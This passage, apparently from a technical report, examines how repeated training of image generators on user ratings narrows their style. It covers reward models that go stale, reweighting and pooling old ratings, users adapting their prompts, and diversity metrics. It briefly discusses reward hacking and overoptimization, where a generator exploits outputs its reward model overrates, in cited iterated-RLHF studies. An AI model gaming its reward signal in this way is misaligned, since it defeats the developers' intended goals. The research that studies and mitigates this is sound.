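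*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that a similar loop settles even faster, and that the similarity between successive images is generally above 0.75 from the second iteration onward. This means that each chain soon stops changing much, but different chains could still settle on very different images.

These chains show that a glossy, generic look can come from what the models learned before anyone rated their output in the loop. They are not rating loops, though, and they don't show that a company's next model will narrow. To measure how much users' choices contribute to narrowing, a developer could run a second loop with the same generator, number of images and training, but with the images picked at random. Any narrowing that also appears in the second loop doesn't come from users' choices.

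## Checking whether earlier ratings still apply to a newer model

Earlier ratings remain accurate records of which of two outputs a person chose, but a reward model trained on them can score a newer model's outputs inaccurately. For example, a reward model fitted to version 7's images has to score version 8's, and some of those look unlike anything in its training data.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly retraining a chat model in production, trained each reward model on all the rating batches collected up to a certain date, then tested it on later batches. The reward models picked the preferred answer only about 55–60% of the time for static chat data and 50–55% for interactive chats, where chance is 50%. On the batch from its own date, the December 2024 reward model got 74% and 67%, respectively. The raters or their requests may also have changed between batches, so the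 new outputs may not account for the whole drop.

Image reward models have the same problem. *HPSv3* (2025), the paper that introduced the reward model of that name, pointed out that earlier scorers such as HPSv2 and PickScore had learned mainly from Stable Diffusion images, and that nobody had validated them on other generators. *HPSv3++* (2026) reported a similar problem with HPSv3. While a generator trained on HPSv3's scores, the standard deviation of the scores among images for one prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82. Some of that drop was correct, because the images were becoming more alike, but the reward model was also getting worse at distinguishing better images from worse ones.

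### How coverage decays

Selection steadily reduces the evidence about styles that raters like slightly less, such as style C in the earlier three-style example. Suppose the developer collects 10,000 ratings per round, each comparing two randomly chosen outputs. If a share p of the outputs are in style C, then a fraction 1 − (1 − p)² of the pairs include at least one C output, and a fraction p² include two.

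| Rounds of selection (very many candidates) | Share of style C | Pairs that include C | Pairs of C against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4,375 | 625 |
| 5 | 6% | 1,164 | 36 |
| 10 | 1% | 199 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.01 |

The numbers in the last column fall fastest, and those pairs are the only direct evidence of what makes one C image better than another. The other pairs mostly show how C ranks against the rest. By round 16, even that ranking is uncertain. If raters choose C in 40% of comparisons, an estimate from 20 pairs has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the developer can't tell a mild dislike from a tie.

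The fresh ratings are still excellent evidence about style A, which now makes up almost all of the output. The best evidence about style C is in the old ratings from round 0, which is a good reason to keep them.

### Why more ratings of the old outputs may not help

Collecting more ratings of version 7's images can fail to solve the problem, even with unlimited ratings. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for misspecified reward models, meaning ones that can't reproduce the raters' preferences exactly under any setting of their parameters. Real reward models are probably all misspecified to some degree.

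Such a model has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on which outputs it has to fit. Let θ_old be the parameters that fit preferences best on the old generator's outputs, and θ_new the parameters that fit best on the new generator's. Then

error of θ_old on new outputs ≥ error of θ_new on new outputs

This is true by definition. More ratings of old outputs only bring the fitted parameters closer to θ_old, so the gap between the two sides remains.

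Suppose raters like saturated color up to a point, and their true reward for saturation s is 2s − s², which peaks at 1. Suppose also that the reward model can only fit a straight line. If nearly all of version 7's images have saturation spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line rises by about 1 per unit, and training on it pushes saturation up. If version 8's images are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line for them falls by 1 per unit. A million more ratings of version 7's images would make the estimate of the rising line more precise, but its slope would still have the wrong sign for version 8's images.

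A reward model that could fit the curve exactly would avoid this problem, as long as version 7 at least sometimes produced each kind of output that version 8 produces. So a larger reward model may help more than a larger set of old ratings.

### Reweighting the old ratings

Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to refit the reward model on the same ratings, but to count each pair according to how likely the new generator would be to produce it. This is importance weighting, a standard statistical method. For a pair of outputs A and B, the weight is

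w = (p_new(A) × p_new(B)) / (p_old(A) × p_old(B))

If the new generator is three times as likely as the old one to produce A and half as likely to produce B, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The formula assumes that the prompts and the raters' choice probabilities haven't changed, so both cancel out.

The full method works in stages. The developer trains the generator on the current reward model, refits the reward model with new weights, and trains the generator again. The KL penalty, which originally kept the generator close to its starting point, now keeps it close to the previous stage's generator.

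The main experiments trained language models to summarize posts, using a large reward model in place of human raters. For the smallest model, summaries from standard training beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Three stages of the new method, which required no new ratings, raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. For a model from another family, the figure rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on chat were smaller, for instance from 66.1% to 69.5%.

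How much the weights themselves contributed is less clear. In a separate single-run test, standard training reached 59.6%, and moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised it to 67.5% while keeping the original reward model. Adding the reweighted reward model brought it to 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement in that test therefore came from letting the generator move further. The weights were also very mild. Raw weights vary so widely that a few pairs can dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. (The ratios for whole texts can be far larger than a million, so the correction wasn't zero.)

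The formula is also difficult to apply in a rating loop because it needs the old generator's probability for every rated output, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. Diffusion models, which make most generated images, don't readily supply these probabilities, and a pool of ratings on images from many models would need them from each model.

The other difficulty is that full weights remove almost all the evidence about disappearing styles. When C falls from 25% to 0.1%, a pair of two C images gets a weight of 1/62,500. The 625 old pairs of this kind then count for 0.01 of a pair, the same number a fresh round would supply on average. The refitted reward model suits the current generator, but it would be a poor guide for a developer who wanted to bring style C back.

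### Comparing pairs instead of scoring outputs

Another response is to compare outputs instead of scoring each one separately. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model, which takes two outputs and returns the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. They argue that such a model depends much less than a reward model on which generator produced the data. A developer could then keep it from round to round and add new ratings, while a reward model would need "complete relearning".

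A Bradley-Terry score summarizes how an output fares against the other outputs in the pool. Munos and colleagues proved that if no set of scores reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the mix of outputs that people rated.

Suppose raters choose watercolors over ink drawings, ink drawings over photographs, and photographs over watercolors, each two times in three. (A group can produce such a cycle even if every individual is consistent.) If the three styles are equally common in the pool, they all get the same score. If ink drawings make up 80% of the pool and the other styles 10% each, watercolors score well and photographs score badly because both are mostly compared with ink drawings. The best-fitting scores then predict that watercolors beat photographs 72% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. This error occurs without any change in taste, and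 even unlimited ratings would not remove it. A perfect preference model would predict 33% for either pool.

This advantage holds only for pairs that the data cover. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an approximate model, the result may still depend on where the ratings came from. Like a reward model, a preference model trained on version 7's images must extrapolate to version 8's. Their experiments also compare ways of training a summarizer, so they don't test how well a preference model works when the generator changes. Pairwise models seem worth using when raters' tastes conflict, but they don't solve the coverage problem.

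### Pooling old ratings and restarting the generator

The usual practice is to rate the new outputs and fit the reward model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how best to do this over four rounds. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on a reward model fitted to ratings.)

Wolf and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have been expensive and hard to check against. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose between the answers. They trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, on these choices, then trained the language model on the smaller model's scores. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could see when the small model's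 scores rose without a matching rise in the gold score. This effect, called overoptimization, is how reward hacking shows up in such experiments. They ran nearly every setup eight times.

They compared three decisions.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which ratings to use | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round | Pooling was clearly best, and the sample did slightly better than the latest round |
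| Which reward model to use | Latest only; average of all scores; lowest of all scores; average of the models' parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the generator starts | Base model; latest model; a blend of the two | Restarting from the base model was the most robust |

With a single round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. When the language model restarted from the base model in each round, all three ways of using the ratings prevented this collapse. Pooling gave the highest scores, especially at moderate distances, but it also gave the reward model up to four times as much data, and training took more compute with each round. The constant-size sample is a fairer test of whether old ratings add something that new ones lack, and it showed only a slight benefit, so much of pooling's advantage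 may come from having more data.

Combining reward models helped more when the models were larger. With 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest came close to the pooled approach by the fourth round. The blended starting point also improved.

Continuing from the latest model worked badly. Once it had exploited one reward model, training with a better one in the next round couldn't restore its performance, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Its outputs had become so uniform that there were few distinct alternatives left for training to reinforce. Blending improved results on average but couldn't repair the worst runs. Restarting avoids inheriting such damage, but it discards the previous round's gains and limits how far the generator can develop.

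Most gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The experiments used small language models, so three rounds may not be the limit for image generators. A more serious limitation is that the gold model's preferences stayed fixed, so old ratings remained as accurate as new ones, which favors pooling. If users' tastes change, some of the pooled ratings will be out of date.

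The advice to restart seems to conflict with the results of Ackermann and colleagues, who did better by letting each stage continue from the last. The difference may be due to the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues used a β of 0.05, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, which presumably let the generator drift much further before anyone corrected the reward model. Their rewards may be on different scales, so the two values aren't strictly comparable. Continuing appears to be safe only if the previous round stopped before the generator did much damage.

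Pooling ratings across models is already common for images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairwise votes from Arena, a public leaderboard. The votes, collected from April 2025 to June 2026, cover more than 100 generators, so they should include far more styles than one company's ratings of its own latest version.

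### How a generator can keep ahead of its reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how the loop can fail even with fresh ratings in every round. Training moves the generator toward outputs that the reward model overrates. Raters see these outputs, and the refitted reward model lowers their scores. By then, the generator has changed and can move to other outputs that the reward model overrates. Gauthier et al. call the result alignment collapse, in which scores stay high but the generator never converges on outputs that raters want.

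In their analysis, the cause is that ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the generator's outputs shape the next reward model. The full gradient (the direction in which training should adjust the generator) therefore has a second term for this influence, which they call parameter steering. Standard methods leave out this term.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, puts an approximation of the term back. In its simplest form, it adds this correction to each output's reward:

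−γ × (predicted reward − true reward) × (sensitivity of the prediction)

Sensitivity is the squared length of the prediction's gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction penalizes overrated outputs and favors underrated ones. Since nobody knows the true reward, a practical version estimates the error from how scores changed between the last two versions of the reward model. If refitting has just lowered an output's score, the method treats it as still overrated. In one run, this estimate had the right sign 93% of the time.

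Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a small language model, using a second model to simulate the raters and a third to judge the answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version that used the simulated raters' true preferences beat standard training in 63% of comparisons. The practical version won 55%, with 374 ties, which is a small advantage from a single training run.

Gauthier and colleagues' tests of simpler fixes may be more useful. In an artificial task with a known best answer, standard training collapsed when the reward model was small and learned only from the 50 latest samples. Enlarging the reward model from 32 to 256 units per layer largely removed the problem. Keeping all the earlier ratings did too, but keeping 500 samples did not reliably help. These tests covered only the artificial task, but the results are consistent with Wolf and colleagues' work on pooling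 and Ackermann and colleagues' work on misspecification. A developer should probably try a larger reward model and a complete rating history before changing the training method.

### Checks before reusing old ratings

The most direct check is to have people rate a few hundred pairs of the new model's outputs and measure how often the old reward model's scores match their preferences. With 400 pairs and an accuracy around 70%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop like the one in *CharacterFlywheel*. Both images in a pair should come from the new model, because training compares images from a single generator, and pairs with one image from a good generator and one from a bad generator are too easy to rank. *HPSv3++* built its new rating set this way, with six images per prompt from one recent generator.

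The reward model's accuracy can also fall even if the earlier ratings still apply, because selection makes outputs more alike and raters are then closely split on more pairs. In the earlier example, even a perfect reward model would agree with raters only 55% of the time when comparing styles A and B.

Calibration is a better test. The developer groups the fresh pairs by the reward model's predicted probability and checks whether raters choose the favored image about as often as predicted. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did something similar for a language model answering questions with known answers. Over the 25,600 answers the model gave as it changed during training, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.074 for the paper's reward and 0.141 for a more conventional one. Creative work has no answer key, so the same test needs fresh ratings throughout training.

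The developer should also break the results down by style. At a share of 0.1%, style C would appear in about one of 400 random pairs, so the overall accuracy would barely change even if the reward model were very inaccurate on it. To check C, the developer would need to deliberately generate more of it.

To decide whether to keep the old ratings, the developer can train one reward model on only the new ratings and another on both sets, then compare their accuracy on new pairs that neither was trained on. If adding the old ratings lowers accuracy, they probably conflict with the new ones or outweigh them, and giving them less weight may help. Having people rate some old pairs again would show whether the raters' choices have changed. Some pairs should also compare a version 7 image with a version 8 image, so that the two sets of scores can be compared.

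*HPSv3++* offers a way to train on new ratings without losing what was learned from the old ones. When an update from the new ratings would worsen the fit to the old ones, the method removes the conflicting part of the update. This preserves old preferences even if they are no longer valid, so the method makes sense only after the old ratings have passed the other checks.

A narrow spread in a reward model's scores for images of the same prompt can signal an unfamiliar generator, and checking for it requires no new ratings. *HPSv3++* reports that these scores spread out more when the images come from a familiar generator. For the original HPSv3, the standard deviation was 3.53 on a generator in its training data and 2.79 on a newer one. After training on ratings of the newer generator, the figures were 3.65 and 5.63, respectively. A narrow spread can also mean that the images are alike, so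 it is a reason to collect ratings but doesn't prove that the earlier ones no longer apply.

Unrated outputs can also help to adapt an old reward model, within limits. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, proved that, if the true preferences are the same in both places,

error on new outputs ≤ error on old outputs + (K/2) × distance between old and new outputs

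where K is the steepest rate at which the reward model's score can change as the output changes. Their method trains the reward model on old ratings while making its internal representations of old and new outputs hard to tell apart. When they moved from rating short arguments to rating whole student essays, this raised the correlation with the true ratings from 0.52 to 0.58. A reward model trained on ratings of the essays themselves reached 0.86.

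## Checking whether users' prompts and tastes follow the model

Old ratings are useful only while users keep asking for similar things and choosing in similar ways, and a deployed generator can change both. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical account of this kind of feedback. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

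### When repeated retraining settles

Their central concept is the distribution map, D(θ). It takes the parameters θ of a deployed model and returns the distribution of data that the developer will collect after deploying it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model. With a distribution map, each round of retraining looks like this:

next θ = the parameters with the lowest average error on D(current θ)

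| Term | Meaning in the rating loop |
|---|---|
| Model θ | A released version: the generator and the reward model used to train it |
| Distribution map D(θ) | The prompts, images and choices that the developer collects after releasing that version |
| Sensitivity | How much those data change when the version changes slightly |
| Stable point | A version that retraining on its own users' ratings would leave unchanged |
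| Optimal point | The version with the lowest error on the data that it brings about itself |

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the last two with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a rating page. Suppose that raters who have never used the generator choose the glossier of two images 60% of the time, and that deploying a model raises this share by 0.3 times the amount by which the model's predicted probability exceeds 50%. The first model predicts 60%, which raises the true figure to 63%. The second predicts 63%, which raises it to 63.9%. The process settles at the stable point, 64.3%, where prediction and behavior agree.

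The optimal model predicts that raters will choose the glossy image 75% of the time. They then choose it 67.5% of the time, so the prediction is wrong, but their choices have become more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 at the stable point. "Optimal" here means best by the developer's error measure, which may not benefit users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, call reducing error by making people's behavior easier to predict "steering", as opposed to "learning".

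Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

sensitivity × responsiveness / curvature < 1

Responsiveness is how much the slope of the error changes when a data point changes. Curvature is how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most the quantity on the left. If that quantity is 0.5, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

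Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained models alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A rating loop could behave like this if users tired of saturated color when the current version was saturated and missed it when the current version was muted. Reward models and generators are neural networks, whose error usually lacks the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real loop will settle.

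A developer can test whether the loop is stable by collecting ratings after a release, retraining on them and checking whether the model changes. But passing this test wouldn't show that the loop was healthy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model brings about never contradict it. A generator that makes only glossy paintings would pass if its users had come to want only those.

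Two assumptions of the basic theory fit creative work badly. The first, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, is that people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Someone who spent a year with version 7 probably doesn't see version 8 that way. The second is that every change in the data comes from the model, although fashions and rival generators change too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore include a share of data that the model can't influence. If that share is a quarter, the rest of the data can be a third more sensitive to the model and retraining will still settle. However, the outside data may also drift, and the retrained model then keeps changing with them. A change in ratings after a release is therefore not enough to show that the release caused it.

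The distribution map also doesn't specify how a model changes the data. In a rating loop, there are at least three ways: users learn to write prompts that suit the model, dissatisfied users leave, and tastes change. The evidence is strongest for users adapting their prompts.

### Prompts that suit the model

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, collected prompts from one of the beginners' channels on Midjourney's Discord server between January 23 and March 1, 2023. After removing prompts that contained images or weren't in English, they had 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. They grouped these into 107,051 threads, each meant to hold one user's attempts at one picture.

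The quarter of prompts that led to an upscale were longer than the rest, averaging 16.7 words against 14.8. They also contained more "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which are popular with users but add little content. Their perplexity was lower, meaning that their wording was easier for the language model GPT-2 to predict. A classifier given only the prompt was right 58% of the time about whether the user had upscaled an image, where guessing would give 50%.

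The prompts also moved in this direction within threads. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the prompts became longer and more complex, repeated more words, used more magic words and became easier for GPT-2 to predict. Midjourney's model didn't learn during these exchanges, so the users were the ones adapting.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations and find some support for both. Users may notice that they left out details, which would explain the longer and more complex prompts. Or they may pick up language that the model handles well, which would explain the magic words and the repetition. The evidence doesn't clearly distinguish the two, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, and a user who adds "highly detailed" may have wanted detail all along. The differences are also small, and the long threads make up only 0.6% of the total and come from unusually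 persistent users.

The second explanation matters more for a rating loop. If a developer trains on upscaled images and their prompts, the data contain language that users adopted because it got better results from the current model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that this could bias the next model even further toward such language. Prompts and images could then become more alike without any change in what people find beautiful.

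A later experiment gives better evidence that the model causes the change. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as they could in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that silently rewrote prompts, without telling them which. People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, and their images were closer to the target by about 0.19 standard deviations (0.0164 on a similarity scale).

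To find the source of this gain, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts again on the other model. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 improved by 0.0084 when run on DALL-E 3, about half of the gain. The other half came from the prompts people wrote while using DALL-E 3, which brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2 and so suited the newer model specifically. Everyone had a fixed target, so changes in taste can't explain the result. The estimate for the prompts' half is less certain than the estimate for the model's half. The experiment also covered only single sessions of about 22 minutes.

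A developer who compares versions 7 and 8 on a fixed list of version 7 prompts may underestimate version 8. Comparing each version on its own users' prompts may overestimate version 8, because it counts users' learning as an improvement in the model.

### Users who leave

Users' tastes can seem to change when some users leave. Suppose that 60% of a service's users prefer glossy images and 40% prefer plain ones. After a release, 10% of those who prefer glossy images and 30% of those who prefer plain ones leave. Of the users who remain, 66% prefer glossy images. After three such releases, 76% do, although nobody has changed their mind. The next reward model would learn a stronger preference for glossy images, which could drive away more of the users who prefer plain ones.

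There is very little public evidence on whether this happens. In the data that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected, 7,831 of the 30,394 users, or 26%, wrote only one prompt. Some may have been disappointed, but others may have moved to another channel, started using images in their prompts or joined just before the collection ended. The dataset doesn't record why anyone stopped. A company has far better data, since it can check whether people who disliked many images were more likely to cancel, and which styles they had asked for.

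### Tastes that move in either direction

The best long-term experiment on changing tastes concerns text. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warmer and more personal for some participants, and colder and more formal for others. Each participant used one version throughout and rated it after every conversation.

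In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings for the two styles did not converge in this way. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like a warm style in the long run.

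People tired of the style that appealed more at first and came to like the other one more. If image users behave the same way, fatigue would weaken a house style's advantage, and familiarity would help any plainer style they had to keep using. But each participant saw only one style, so the trial doesn't show which one they would have chosen in a direct comparison after four weeks. People also stayed attached to the style they tired of. Their sadness at the end of the weekly conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. A company that tracked only usage could miss their fatigue.

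The evidence that people tire of AI images is mostly anecdotal. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a study that interviewed Chinese painters over several years, found that their early excitement had given way to boredom and unease by 2025. One said AI works "all feel a bit too perfect—after a while it's numbing". Professional painters see many more images than most people and have their own reasons to resent AI, so ordinary customers may tire more slowly.

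Some of this weariness may also be about who made a picture. Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and named a favorite. For every picture, people who chose it as their favorite were more likely than others to judge it human-made. The test can't show whether liking a picture made people think it was human-made or thinking so made them like it. On a company's ranking page, everyone knows that all the images are generated, so a general dislike of AI art would probably affect people's choice between two images less than their decision to use the service at all.

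Exposure can also raise people's standards. In a hiring experiment reported in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 570 American adults judged job applicants shown with photographs. Some also saw eight applicants whose faces were AI-generated and unusually attractive. Compared with participants who saw only real faces, they then rated the same twelve real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, and would have interviewed 72.5% of them rather than 77.4%. Conventionally retouched photographs had no such effect.

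This was a single session about hiring, and Alvero and colleagues don't know which feature of the AI faces caused the drop. They also chose AI faces that earlier raters had scored 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, while the real faces averaged 2.99. Midjourney's ordinary faces differ less from photographs. In the same paper, raters scored version 8's faces 1.62 points higher than photographs, up from 0.97 for version 6. Still, the result suggests how a better generator could lower the rate of likes on unchanged images. A general rise in standards would affect likes and dislikes much more than choices between two images, because it would lower users' opinions of both images in a pair.

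### When tastes follow the generator

Wei and colleagues modeled the opposite possibility, in which people gradually come to prefer whatever the generator produces. They describe each output x by a list of features, φ(x), such as how strongly it resembles each of ten classes. A second list, w, holds the users' current preferences over the same features. The reward of an output is the match between the two lists, φ(x) · w. When the developer trains only on users' picks, the curation formula still gives the new shares, but the rewards now depend on the current w. After each round, the preferences change too:

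new w = (1 − a) × old w + a × average features of the new output

The adaptation rate a sets how far tastes move toward the generator's output in a round. (If w grows longer than 1, the model scales it back.)

Wei and colleagues proved that every output has its own equilibrium, in which the generator makes nothing else and users' preferences match it exactly. They also proved that an output with a large enough head start takes over, which they call "winner lock-in". The required head start is very large. If the classes have completely separate features, the proof covers only a class that already makes up more than 87.5% of the output and that users already strongly prefer. (With enough reference data in every round, the loop instead settles on one outcome wherever it starts.)

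The CIFAR-10 runs in which airplanes took over within 20 rounds start far outside that range, with airplanes at only about 10% of the images. They also provide little evidence about changing tastes, because the simulated users began with all of their preference on airplanes and couldn't shift further toward them. The adaptation rate was 0.01, which leaves at least 82% of the original preference in place after 20 rounds. A fixed preference for airplanes would have been enough to produce the collapse.

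The paper's appendix supports this reading. When Wei and colleagues varied the rate at which preferences adapt, output concentrated most strongly on airplanes at 0.01, where preferences hardly moved. Concentration was slower at 0.3 because preferences quickly adjusted to the early output, a fairly even mix of classes, and became less focused on airplanes. As airplanes spread anyway, they pulled preferences back and the collapse resumed, so adaptation delayed the lock-in in these runs.

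The strength of the preference had a larger effect. In the main runs, users chose an airplane over another picture about 99% of the time. When Wei and colleagues lowered this to about 73%, the classes stayed close to balanced. At that strength, the curation formula, which assumes fixed tastes and perfect copying, predicts more than 95% airplanes after six rounds. The actual shift was much slower, presumably because each round of fine-tuning copied the picks imperfectly. Speed also varied among other generators. A diffusion model reached about 59% airplanes after ten rounds, while GPT-2, trained on news texts with users who preferred sports, passed 90% sports in the same number of rounds.

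A better demonstration would start with users who have no preference. Suppose a generator makes style A 60% of the time and style B 40%, and users like both equally. If tastes are fixed and there are many candidates, the shares never change. But if tastes move a tenth of the way toward the generator's output each round, and a full preference for A is worth one unit of reward, A's share reaches about 80% after ten rounds and 99% after eighteen. The lock-in here depends entirely on changing tastes, and the style that was more common at the start wins.

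It is unknown whether real users behave like this. In every version of the equation that Wei and colleagues discuss, tastes move toward the output, so no version can represent people who tire of a style. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, tastes moved toward the output for some styles and away from it for others. The model also gives all users a single set of preferences, which hides users' departures and disagreements.

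### A test with fixed pairs

To tell these changes apart, a developer can use a fixed pool of image pairs. The pool should include images from several versions of the generator, as well as photographs and human art, with the prompts already attached. Since raters write no prompts and see no new images, changes in prompting or in the generator can't directly alter the results.

If new and long-standing users answer these pairs differently, it could mean either that exposure changed people's tastes or that people with other tastes left. To tell which, the developer also needs users' answers from their first week. Asking every newcomer, or a random sample, to rate 20 pairs would be enough. Later rounds should draw different pairs at random from the same pool, so that people don't repeat answers from memory.

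| Result on the fixed pairs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Long-standing users have changed since their first week, while new arrivals choose as earlier arrivals did | Using the generator changed tastes |
| Long-standing users and new arrivals have changed by similar amounts | Tastes changed outside the service |
| Long-standing users differ from new arrivals but haven't changed since their first week | People with other tastes left, or new arrivals are a different kind of customer |
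| Nobody has changed, but ratings of users' own images have | Prompts or the images themselves changed |

The first row requires comparing two changes, which takes a lot of data. If each of the four groups (long-standing users then and now, earlier and current arrivals) supplies 2,000 independent ratings, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of five or six points between the two changes would be detectable. Repeated ratings from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. New arrivals have probably also seen plenty of AI images elsewhere, which would make the effect of exposure look smaller than it is.

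Some raters should also score single images, including the photographs. If those scores fall while choices between pairs stay the same, raters' standards have risen but their relative tastes haven't changed. Asking raters afterward whether they thought each image was human-made would help identify a reaction against AI images in general.

For the last row of the table, the developer can repeat the replay that Jahani and colleagues used. Suppose 50% of version 7's images are glossy with its own users' prompts. Version 8 produces 60% glossy images from those same prompts and 70% from its own users' prompts. Half of the 20-point increase then comes from the model and half from the prompts. The developer should use prompts from the same people before and after the release, since otherwise some users leaving could account for part of the increase attributed to prompts.

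Random assignment would give the clearest answer about tastes. A company could give some new users the normal house style and others a more varied default for a month, then test both groups on the fixed pairs. It should also test people who stopped using the service, paying them to take part, because leaving them out would bring back the problem of departures. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people used the AI once and returned a month later. A similar group for images would show how much tastes change over a month without regular use of the generator.

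## Measuring whether a house style narrows from version to version

A generator's style can change a lot between versions without becoming narrower. If version 7 made blue and orange paintings and version 8 makes pink and green ones, users will notice a new look, but the output may be as varied as before. A style can also narrow without anyone noticing, because each user sees mostly their own images. To test for narrowing, an auditor has to give both versions the same prompts and compare how varied the results are.

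### What the measures count

Most measures use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The simplest measure of variety is the average distance between the lists for two images made from the same prompt.

The measured difference between two images depends on the network used to compare them. According to *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026), LPIPS compares spatial feature maps, while DreamSim reflects human judgments of similarity in appearance, pose and layout. LPIPS can therefore show a large change when a lighthouse moves from left to right, even if the style is the same. DreamSim is probably better for measuring a house style, though it also mixes style with layout.

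An average distance can't distinguish eight fairly different images from two pictures repeated four times each. The Vendi score can. It estimates the effective number of different images in a set, and *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) gives its range as 1, when all the images are identical, to N, when all N are completely different. The formula is

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × log λ)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between images, divided by N. They add up to 1 and describe how the variation divides among independent directions.

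Suppose an auditor asks two versions of a generator for eight images each of a lighthouse. Every pair of version 7's images is 0.57 apart. Version 8 returns four copies of one picture and four of another, with a distance of 0 between copies and 1 between the two pictures. Of its 28 pairs, 16 combine the two pictures, so the average distance is 16/28, also 0.57. Suppose also that the auditor has ten reference pictures of lighthouses in different styles, and that version 7's images resemble six of them and version 8's only two.

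| Measure | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Eigenvalues above zero | 0.5 once, 0.071 seven times | 0.5 twice |
| Vendi score | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Coverage of the reference set | 60% | 20% |

Coverage of a reference set is the share of its images that have at least one generated image close to them. This differs from the coverage of rated outputs discussed earlier. The score depends heavily on the choice of reference set. A generator that makes only paintings, however varied, will cover little of a set of photographs.

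### Within a prompt, across prompts and between versions

Variety within a prompt and variety across prompts can differ sharply. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) measured both for several image generators in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*. Among the three models that took pictures as input, PerCo, a compression model that reconstructs a picture from a small amount of data, had the lowest variety within a prompt and the highest across prompts. It reconstructed each picture almost the same way every time, but the input pictures were varied.

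A generator can produce varied images for each prompt and still have a narrow house style. Eight images of a lighthouse may differ in composition but share the same lighting and palette as the generator's images of cats and street scenes. Variety across prompts therefore matters more for tracking house style than variety within a prompt, but it is harder to measure because most of the distance between an image of a lighthouse and one of a cat comes from the subject. If a new version follows prompts better, its images of different subjects may become more distinct, which could hide a narrowing of style.

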